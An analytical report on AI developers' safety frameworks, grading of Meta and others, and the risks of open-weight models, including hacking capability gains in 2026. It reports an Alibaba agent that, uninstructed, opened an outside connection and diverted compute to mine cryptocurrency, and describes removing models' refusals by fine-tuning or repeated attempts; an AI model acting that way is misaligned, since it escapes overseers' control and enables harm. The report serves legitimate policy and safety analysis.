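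Meta received an F on existential safety, as did every company outside the top three. The reviewers acknowledged that Meta had begun to engage with such risks. The institute's summary lists Meta's rules on loss of control among several efforts that the panel judged "entirely inadequate". In the detailed findings, however, that phrase comes from one reviewer writing about Anthropic's plan, so it is unclear whether anyone applied it to Meta.

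Some of Meta's other grades have little to do with how it releases models. It received a D- for current harms, where one reviewer called it "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding in a New Mexico case about whether Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. A reader who sees only the D+ could mistake it for a judgement on Meta's framework. The institute also had no results for Muse Spark from any of its four sets of safety benchmarks, so the reviewers had to rely more on Meta's wider record.

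### How one framework earned good and bad marks

Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks. Working for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, they scored twelve companies on 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Each criterion has a fixed weight, and scores range from 0% for not mentioning the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 marks.

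They assessed Meta's 2025 framework. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally.

| Group | Meta's score | Meta's rank among 12 | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 3rd | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 2nd | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 7th | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 9th | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
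| Overall | 21% | 4th | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Meta did well on criteria about what a company is trying to prevent. Its list of catastrophic outcomes earned 75% as a description of the risks it would not accept, and its threat scenarios helped it to 41% for risk modelling. Both were the best marks of any company. It did badly on criteria about who checks the company's work, with 0% for internal audit, 0% for a dedicated risk officer and 10% for outside audit.

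Meta's second place in risk analysis also sounds better than its score of 27%. A company that copied the best-scoring passage from its competitors on every criterion would reach only 39% in risk analysis and 54% overall. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in so young a field, since their criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But Meta's 15% in risk governance is hard to blame on the immaturity of the science, because a company could reach 75% there by copying its competitors.

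Some of Meta's better marks show the limits of the method. Meta earned 50% for its qualitative risk thresholds, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, although on a literal reading no model could have reached its Critical level. It also earned 50% for its promise to stop development, which depended on the same threshold. The researchers noted the weakness of the "uniquely enable" condition but did not try to measure how well each rule was designed. They concede that a company could score well for having thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model.

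Meta's 2026 framework would probably earn different marks. It would gain for naming two responsible officials and probably lose for allowing development of a Critical model to continue. It could also gain for its refusal scores for biology, which give it an example of a measurable safeguard target. No company received more than 10% for such targets, so Meta's mark could rise even though this one is easy to meet.

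### How far the raters agree

The two assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took the four headings for its safety-framework domain from SaferAI and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, but its own panel did the grading. If both organisations praise Meta's threat modelling, that is partly because they looked at similar evidence under the same headings.

Stelling and colleagues add up fixed weights and publish their reasoning for every mark, while the institute averages its experts' overall impressions. Five companies appear in both assessments, which rank them in the same order except for Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead because it made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, where Google DeepMind used more discretionary language. The institute's experts gave Google DeepMind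 the higher grade for its framework, and a much higher one overall. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, had the widest gap, with 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. Like the index, it covers more than the framework.

A one-point difference means little when many marks depend on choosing between "partially addressed" at 25% and "moderately addressed" at 50%. But which company ranks higher depends on whether a rater gives more weight to explicit promises or to research and published test results. The promises are more relevant to whether Meta can be held to its word.

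SaferAI also keeps a public ranking online, last updated in July 2026. The first version, from October 2024, graded everything a company had published, but the later study graded only frameworks, so a company's scores in the two are not comparable. SaferAI has a conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework, which then came third overall and second for governance in SaferAI's own study. The researchers disclose this, and G42's promise of annual outside audits is unusually firm, but SaferAI is still in a poor position to grade a framework it helped write.

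The simplest test is whether a company kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework, which METR and the institute both track. This test is lenient, since Cohere passes even though Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 8%, the lowest score of the twelve. The institute's experts were also lenient. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for safety frameworks although neither had one, partly because both had dedicated safety teams and had signed general commitments. xAI, which does have a framework, got only a D.

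### Whether openness lowers the grades

One of the index's 37 indicators does count against publishing weights. It measures whether a company prevents people from removing its safeguards through fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where safety filters stay on, from the release of full weights. It recorded that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. Researchers' attempts at such safeguards have been easy to undo, so an open-weight developer can hardly do well on this indicator.

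This indicator probably has little effect on the overall grade. If the experts weighted all indicators equally, it would count for a ninth of one domain, or 1/54 of the total, and going from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 points. Z.ai would rise from 0.88 to 0.95 and still get a D-, and Mistral would still fail. The experts could have given the indicator more weight, but their grades for current harms, the domain it belongs to, don't suggest that they did. Z.ai, whose frontier weights are public, received a C- in that domain, while Meta and xAI, which keep theirs private, received a D- and an F.

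Another indicator, user privacy, favours openness. The institute considers whether customers can run a company's best model on their own hardware, which keeps their data away from the developer. Its evidence sheet appears to list Meta's best model as one they can run this way, although the sheet on fine-tuning lists the weights of Muse Spark as protected.

The index may also favor open-weight developers because its benchmarks test each model as the developer released it. On one benchmark of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 0.94 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.93. But users can retrain only GLM-5.1 to comply with such requests, and the scores do not reflect that difference.

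The list of safety incidents has a similar gap. For OpenAI and Google, it includes lawsuits from families who blame chatbots for suicides. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, it includes an exposed database, excessive collection of user data and the theft of source code, but no harm that someone caused with a downloaded model. Such harm occurs, but it is much harder to trace to a developer because the developer has no record of the conversation.

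Some of SaferAI's criteria also fit open releases badly. One group covers security against weight theft, for which Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10%. If Meta plans to publish a model, that security matters only until release. But it remains essential for a model Meta has decided to hold back, so the low mark reflects a real weakness in a framework whose strongest rule was "Do not release".

Openness alone cannot explain the low grades. xAI has published the weights of its old Grok 1 model but not those of its frontier models, and it still failed, partly because its image generator produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. OpenAI came second overall despite releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. The four companies without a framework all scored below 0.9, and one of them, Alibaba, kept its best model private.

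Meta's D+ covers a period when its best model was closed, before it released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. The grade therefore doesn't show how the experts would judge Meta's decision to publish a model whose predecessor it had rated High before safeguards.

### Documents and decisions

None of the 37 indicators measures whether a framework has caused a company to stop, delay or change a release. SaferAI grades companies on whether they promise to halt development, but not on whether they have ever done so. It would give two companies with identical frameworks the same marks even if only one followed its framework.

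Grading only the final text of xAI's framework would miss two important events. Stelling and colleagues report that an early draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. The researchers noticed both events because they also compared versions of the framework and followed what the company did.

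Grades can also be too low, because a company may test its models carefully but publish little about it, as DeepSeek may do. The researchers accept that they may underrate such companies and overrate those that make detailed promises but follow through poorly. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell the two apart. A low grade is therefore weak evidence that a company is reckless, but much better evidence that it has published few promises outsiders can hold it to.

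The index does look at some conduct, since it counts the tests that companies ran on their flagship models. The experts noted that Meta had done more internal and outside testing than before, though none on manipulation. But testing is only the first half of the "if-then" structure. A company could run every test the institute asks about, find a dangerous ability, release the model anyway and still get a high grade for risk assessment.

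### Objections to the raters

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning body, chooses the indicators, compiles the evidence and selects the panel. Several panel members also have strong views. The institute's website quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, as accusing companies of planning releases "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". David Krueger, another computer scientist, calls their lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

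A panel with different views would probably have graded existential safety differently. Whether a company deserves an F for having no plan to control superhuman AI depends partly on how likely one thinks such AI is. The panel's opinions matter much less on questions anyone can check, such as whether Mistral has published a framework or whether Meta's framework provides for an audit. The panel also has broader expertise than the quotations suggest. Its members include Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

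Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are harder to defend. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. A company could oppose that ban and still be careful with its models.

The survey may also affect the ranking in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and they hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also have raised their scores, because the answers became evidence and the institute admits it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not answer, so answering could easily have put Z.ai in fifth place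 instead of Alibaba.

Raters still have a good reason to give low marks for silence. If they assumed the best about anything a company kept private, companies would do better by publishing less. The expert reviewers also don't always mark companies down for disclosing bad news. Alibaba researchers reported that an experimental agent had, without instruction, opened a connection from the company's cloud to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it".

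The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not penalise companies for operating under laws instead of voluntary promises. It concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect that regulation and not the companies' own leadership on safety. These ratings are therefore a poor guide to how each company decides whether to publish a model.

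xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the index's survey. It was the first time xAI had not done so since the first edition.

On its website, the Future of Life Institute advises companies on how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". For Meta it recommends measurable thresholds, an audit of the framework and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The audit would help most, because someone other than Meta would check whether the company had followed its own rules. For Mistral and DeepSeek, the first recommendation is to publish a full framework. Either could do so within weeks and probably get a better grade without changing how it decides whether to release a model.

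## The case for light frameworks

Stricter paperwork may achieve little if Mistral or DeepSeek could earn a better grade for its safety framework without changing how it releases models. Defenders of open models have several reasons for keeping frameworks light, some of them strong. But many of these reasons support only the view that developers should usually publish their weights, which they could do under strict rules. A rule that stopped one model in fifty would still let people download the other forty-nine.

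### The risk that a release adds

Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the first question about a model should be whether it enables more harm than information people could quickly find through a search engine (reprinted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already turned this idea, marginal risk, into a six-step procedure and applied it to two kinds of misuse. Some co-authors worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which benefit from open models.

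| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the attackers | Anyone from lone hackers to states looks for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
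| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms take images down |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None found of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can now make images of a specific person easily |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can run the same models on their own systems | Poorly, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
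| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and the balance with attackers doesn't shift dramatically | People will go on misusing models already released |

They concluded that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, but considerably to the danger from fake sexual images. So the procedure isn't permissive in itself, though fake sexual images appear on neither of Meta's lists of catastrophic outcomes.

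Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk. Such a study also doesn't show that the risk hasn't increased. A developer that publishes weights whenever nobody has proved an added risk puts the whole burden of proof on its critics, which the paper does not recommend. Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure cannot settle a release decision, because it cannot weigh benefits against risks and misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

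A developer that followed the six steps would have a heavier framework than most companies have now. It would need to name the attackers it is considering, choose a baseline, write down its assumptions and assess its releases together, since several releases that each add little risk can add a lot combined. Few developers do this. Nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues proposed the steps, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

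The US government made the same comparison in July 2024, in a study of open weights ordered by President Biden. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, carried it out. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) weighed marginal risks and benefits, and considered whether the government should regulate open models specifically or deal with the risks more broadly. According to an NTIA fact sheet (2024), the agency advised the government to monitor for new risks but not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems".

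This was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129 on it, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. NTIA's advice also does little to justify an empty framework, because nobody can monitor for a risk without deciding what would count as a sign of it.

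### How far open models trail the closed ones

The second argument is that open models lag behind the best closed ones, so society has time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues rely on this lag when they propose lighter checks for releases that are much less capable than the best closed models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag was the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up even if it beat the older closed model in only 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required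 the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

Epoch thinks its figure may understate the true gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking alone. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. One set of tests had 70 tasks, each requiring a specific skill, from puzzles a data analyst might solve to problems for people with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. The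 network it describes best requires 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, since it has fewer networks than tasks and a model with the necessary hacking skills may still get stuck if it plans poorly.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
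| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Single hacking skills, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Single hacking skills, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

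The October 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, cautions that such comparisons test every model in the same simple set-up, while companies train their models to work inside particular coding tools. It's hard to tell which side this favours.

AISI describes the lag as a window for defenders who have access to the best closed systems, and it helps only those defenders. Nobody controls how quickly the window closes. No open-weight developer has promised to stay four months behind, and a company whose framework contains no working threshold would have no rule to apply if it caught up. The lag therefore justifies being relaxed about most open releases today, but it doesn't justify leaving working thresholds out of a framework.

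### The cyber advance of 2026

AI models' recent progress in hacking is the hardest evidence to answer for those who defend light frameworks on the grounds of marginal risk or open models' lag behind closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and called Mythos Preview a major advance.

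At first, events went the way the lag argument predicts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after gaining access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase was due to the model, but Mozilla had clearly used its head start.

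Open models soon got closer. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's refusals. These discussions aren't evidence of attacks, but they show interest from the people the refusals were supposed to stop. Low prices may also attract them. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. GLM-5.3 followed in August and, in Anthropic's test, built nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview.

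Epoch then found that defenders' work can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into exploits that need only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing more bugs during the lag therefore isn't enough, because the fixes also have to reach users before attackers can use them.

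These results undermine the 2024 conclusion about automated searches for flaws, but not the procedure that produced it. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Mozilla did, but most organisations did not. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says American companies limit their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations. The assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically also looks much less safe after April 2026. Someone who repeated the six steps today might still find that GLM-5.3 adds little risk, but would need new evidence to show it.

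Defenders of open models draw their best evidence from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and data. Two OpenAI models broke into it during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. ORF Middle East adds that nobody drawing up a list of approved customers can anticipate who will be attacked next.

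Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. He is probably right about hospitals, which would need someone to build and maintain their defences however good the open models were. But he doesn't explain what Hugging Face should have done in July.

The case against reserving hacking ability for a short list of customers is therefore strong, but it gives less support to light frameworks. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A framework that held back models at the level of Mythos Preview would still have left Hugging Face with the model it used. The next victim might need a stronger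 model, and a strict threshold would then do real harm by withholding it.

### Research, competition and independence

Openness has benefits beyond defence. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights. Others can repeat their experiments only if the model stays available, and closed developers regularly retire old versions. AISI's model transparency team uses open models for some of its safety research. Kapoor and colleagues concede that some research, such as tracing where a model's prejudices came from, also needs the training data.

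Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on top of models, but not among suppliers of chips and computing power. They also think a variety of models is safer, because if thousands of services depend on one model, a single flaw affects all of them, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors. Open weights also let people other than the developer decide how a model should behave. Mistral made the same point when it warned against a few companies deciding for everyone.

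People with opposing aims use national independence to argue for open models. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024) counted America's geopolitical interests among the benefits of open models. ORF Middle East values them because they free other countries from depending on American approval, and argues that for most states they may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near term. Both can be right, but an American company that publishes weights to strengthen the United States will also help other countries depend on it less.

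Zuckerberg made the broadest case for light frameworks on 10 August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety", and in a video he called it "inherently problematic" to think that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power. His 2024 essay had argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. This works where the side with more computing power wins, but less well in hacking, where, as Kapoor and colleagues note, an attacker needs only one usable flaw and a defender has to deal with them all.

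Meta has a commercial interest in this view, and Fortune (2026) reports that critics derided Zuckerberg's essay as fantastical. According to Business Standard, he wanted the United States to ease restrictions on training data and rethink its policy on distillation, since foreign laboratories face fewer limits on data. Neither request concerns safety thresholds, and he also promised more oversight of releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board is to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. These plans suggest that he did not think his case for open weights required a weaker framework.

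Meta's own record also suggests that a light framework does little to protect openness. Meta stopped publishing its leading models after the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025, according to Business Standard. Its framework had hardly any binding rules, and it made the change for business reasons, not because a safety threshold required it. People who relied on Meta's open models still lost access to the next generation.

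The benefits of open weights can justify a high threshold if the company explains how much risk it accepts in exchange, but they cannot justify leaving the threshold undefined. A hospital that wants to run a model privately doesn't benefit when Meta leaves unclear what would make it withhold the next version. A developer needs an estimate of the risk to weigh it against the benefits, and an undefined threshold doesn't require one.

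### Inspection by outsiders

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models should be significantly safer because many people can examine them. There is good evidence that outsiders do examine them. AISI, CAISI and Epoch have all tested GLM models, and Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights to see what the model would do without its refusals. Z.AI could not have done the same to Anthropic's closed model, Mythos Preview. Outsiders can therefore check an open-weight developer's claims without its permission, which no closed developer's framework allows.

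Outside testing can replace part of a framework. If a company publishes weights and AISI tests them thoroughly a week later, it matters less that the company published few results of its own. But Kapoor and colleagues observe that open weights make such scrutiny possible without guaranteeing it, and most models never attract an outside laboratory's attention. They also noted that in 2023 developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones. That has not lasted everywhere, as the Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed have published safety results for very few of their releases. Outside testing also comes too late to affect the decision to release, which a framework is supposed to govern.

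Inspection also works better with a clear threshold. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks and that a few repeated attempts got round the refusals. The finding is useful, but it can't show that DeepSeek broke a promise, because the company has published no standard for refusals. If a developer says that its model must withstand ten attempts, anyone who downloads the weights can check in an afternoon. Defenders of light frameworks who rely on outside scrutiny should therefore want developers to make exact promises.

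### The burden on small developers

Some costs of safety testing are the same for developers of any size, so a fixed set of duties burdens small developers most. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at 2024 prices. A company with that training budget could not easily pay for a laboratory trial with hundreds of participants.

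NTIA favoured open weights partly because small companies, researchers and non-profit organisations can build on them. Safety frameworks bind the company that trains and publishes a model, not these users. A start-up that downloads a model has no duties under them unless it starts publishing frontier models itself, but it would lose out if strict rules persuaded the original developer to keep the weights private.

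Some tests are inexpensive. AISI's 70 hacking tasks allow five attempts each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or 875 million tokens in total. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2 in its longer tests, running them all would cost about $400. Writing good tasks and employing people who can interpret the results costs far more, but a public institute can do much of that once for everybody. The Trump administration has made this harder. Officials told developers in August that open-weight models would not go through the government's voluntary safety tests, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited by Business Standard.

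So the argument supports letting small developers rely on shared tests and excusing them from the most expensive trials. It doesn't justify leaving their thresholds vague, since writing down a threshold costs almost nothing. It also doesn't apply to Alibaba and Meta, which dominate this dispute. Neither is a small developer, and Meta may spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure this year.

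### Outcomes, abilities and the problem of measurement

Meta originally based its thresholds on outcomes because one ability can serve good and bad ends, and the events of 2026 support that reasoning. Mozilla's staff used Mythos Preview to find flaws so they could repair them, and an attacker would begin with the same search. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even the owner of a closed model has trouble telling legitimate searches from malicious ones. A rule that held back any model able to find serious flaws would therefore penalise the models most useful for defence. It's more sensible to ask whether a model would help somebody cause a disaster.

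But thresholds based on outcomes make measurement harder. Testers can count how many exploits a model builds. To judge an outcome, they must also estimate who would use the exploits, whether the victims would have updated their software, and what the attackers could have done without the model. A company that says the science is too immature for fixed thresholds has therefore chosen the type of threshold that relies most on that science.

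Capability is still hard to measure, and that is the best reason for leaving a framework some slack. Anthropic's test put GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview, while Epoch's broader index put it six or seven months behind the closed frontier. If Z.AI had promised to withhold any model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, it might have broken the promise on Anthropic's numbers and kept it on Epoch's, without anyone acting in bad faith. The usual defence of discretion, that it allows flexibility, has some force here.

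That supports using several tests, revising them often and leaving experts to interpret conflicting results, but it does not support leaving the goal undefined. A town without a reliable river gauge can still decide to evacuate when the water reaches four metres. Meta could likewise have said in 2025 that "significant uplift" meant doubling a novice's chance of success, even though nobody could yet measure this precisely.

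Developers also need a margin of safety when their measurements are poor, especially before an irreversible release. If a town's only road floods when the water reaches four metres, and the gauge may be off by half a metre, residents should leave when it reads three and a half.

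## Proposals that would bind more tightly

Critics have proposed six main changes to the frameworks, each meant to fix a different defect. The changes depend on one another. A precise limit does little good if the company measures against the wrong baseline, and an auditor can do little with rules too vague to break.

### Adding up small increases

If the baseline rises with every new model, risk can keep growing without any rule being broken, so several researchers want to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which one they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk of all models before it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations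 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open weights. It rejects any policy that lets a company justify an open release by comparing it with the company's previous one, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

Comparing a new product with existing ones is not reckless in itself. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, European transport regulators do this under the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that principle allows no increase in risk, while AI companies allow themselves a small increase each time.

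The main drawback of a fixed baseline is that it can block a model that adds no risk. A running total avoids part of this problem. The developer estimates how much risk each release adds on the day it comes out, and stops releasing models when the total reaches a limit. A model that adds no risk doesn't count toward the limit.

The table applies four such rules to the earlier example, in which attackers start with a 1% chance of success and the limit is 2 percentage points.

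| Rule | One company makes six releases, each adding 1.5 points | Six companies make one such release each | A rival has already raised the chance to 10%, and a new model adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the day of release | All six pass | All six pass | Passes |
| Compare with the original 1% | Only the first passes | Only the first passes | Blocked |
| Running total for each company | Only the first passes | All six pass | Passes |
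| Running total shared by all companies | Only the first passes | Only the first passes | Passes |

The shared total gives the most sensible answer in all three cases, but companies would have to agree on it. They would also have a reason to rush, because the first company to publish would use up three-quarters of the allowance and nobody else could then release a similar model. One company can keep its own total without anyone's agreement, but if six companies do so, the chance of an attack can still reach 10%.

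Either total depends on good measurements. No affordable trial can detect a rise of 1.5 points, so a company might record zero for each of six releases and end up with a total of zero. To avoid this, it would have to record the largest increase that its tests could not rule out, but it would then use up its allowance quickly on models that may have added very little.

A company can also be wrong to think its model adds no risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that attackers may not know that a rival's more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to switch to. A famous company might therefore lead more people to misuse AI, even if its model is no better than an obscure one.

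### Limits set before training

Words like "significant" let a company decide what its limit was after it has seen the results. Stelling and colleagues recommend a method adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The company first states its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then works out which test score would signal a danger of exceeding that tolerance, and how well its safeguards must perform if a model reaches that score. If the safeguards fall short, the company stops. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

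A simple calculation shows how a tolerance becomes a limit. Suppose 200 criminal groups attempt a certain attack each year, each success costs the victims $50 million, and a company will accept $50 million a year in added harm. If its model raises the groups' success rate by *u*, the added harm is

200 × *u* × $50 million.

This stays within the tolerance only if *u* is at most 0.5 percentage points. If the company instead keeps the model on its own servers and its monitoring stops nine attacks in ten, the limit for *u* rises to 5 points. The same model could therefore be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish, which is why Tse and colleagues want thresholds for open-weight models set at a lower level of ability. If the company's tests can be wrong by a factor of two, it should halve both limits.

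*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this kind of calculation for companies' published cyber thresholds, expressing each as added annual harm under different release conditions. Its inputs, including the number of attacks and their chance of success, are illustrative guesses, and it does not claim that the results should decide a release.

A company can get almost any limit by changing the guesses. Doubling the number of criminal groups in the example halves the limit. But if the company publishes its inputs, a critic can identify the one that looks wrong, which isn't possible when the limit is only the word "significant". The company also needs the guesses only once, to choose the limit. After that, testers compare a measured score with a written number.

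Governments have already defined some levels of severity. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A company could adopt that definition and would then only have to choose what probability of such an event it will accept.

Another reason for a margin, according to Collman and colleagues, is that tests show the least a model can do, since a later user may get more out of it. They accuse developers of treating this lower bound as an upper bound. They cite NASA, which has often published both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt. Putting the burden of proof on the developer has a similar effect, because a small, noisy trial then counts against a release and the company has a reason to pay for a better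 one.

It matters when a company adopts its thresholds, because once a model is finished the company has already spent the money to train it. xAI dropped its draft thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded them, which would have been harder to explain if the company had adopted them before training. A company must also be able to afford to keep to its thresholds. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training, but later deleted the promise. They found no such promise in the other frameworks they reviewed.

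A limit also has to apply to later versions. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or method of release. These changes include the kind of fine-tuning that improved GLM-5.3's hacking skills, which Meta might treat as too minor to affect a model's risk level. Developers could still dispute which changes are material.

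### Retraining a copy to see how bad it gets

A refusal rate describes the model as the developer uploads it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on one. They made one copy that no longer refused requests and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They then compared the copies with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level in both fields, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

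Removing the refusals was not hard. The refusal rate fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The effect on biology test scores was large. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology copy beat the researchers' rough estimate of an expert's score. Testing only the original would have shown nothing about how much it knew.

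The biology copy was still weaker than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model that could browse the web.

The copy given extra training in hacking hardly improved and still performed worse than o3. No model, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints from the testers. Removing refusals did not help because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time.

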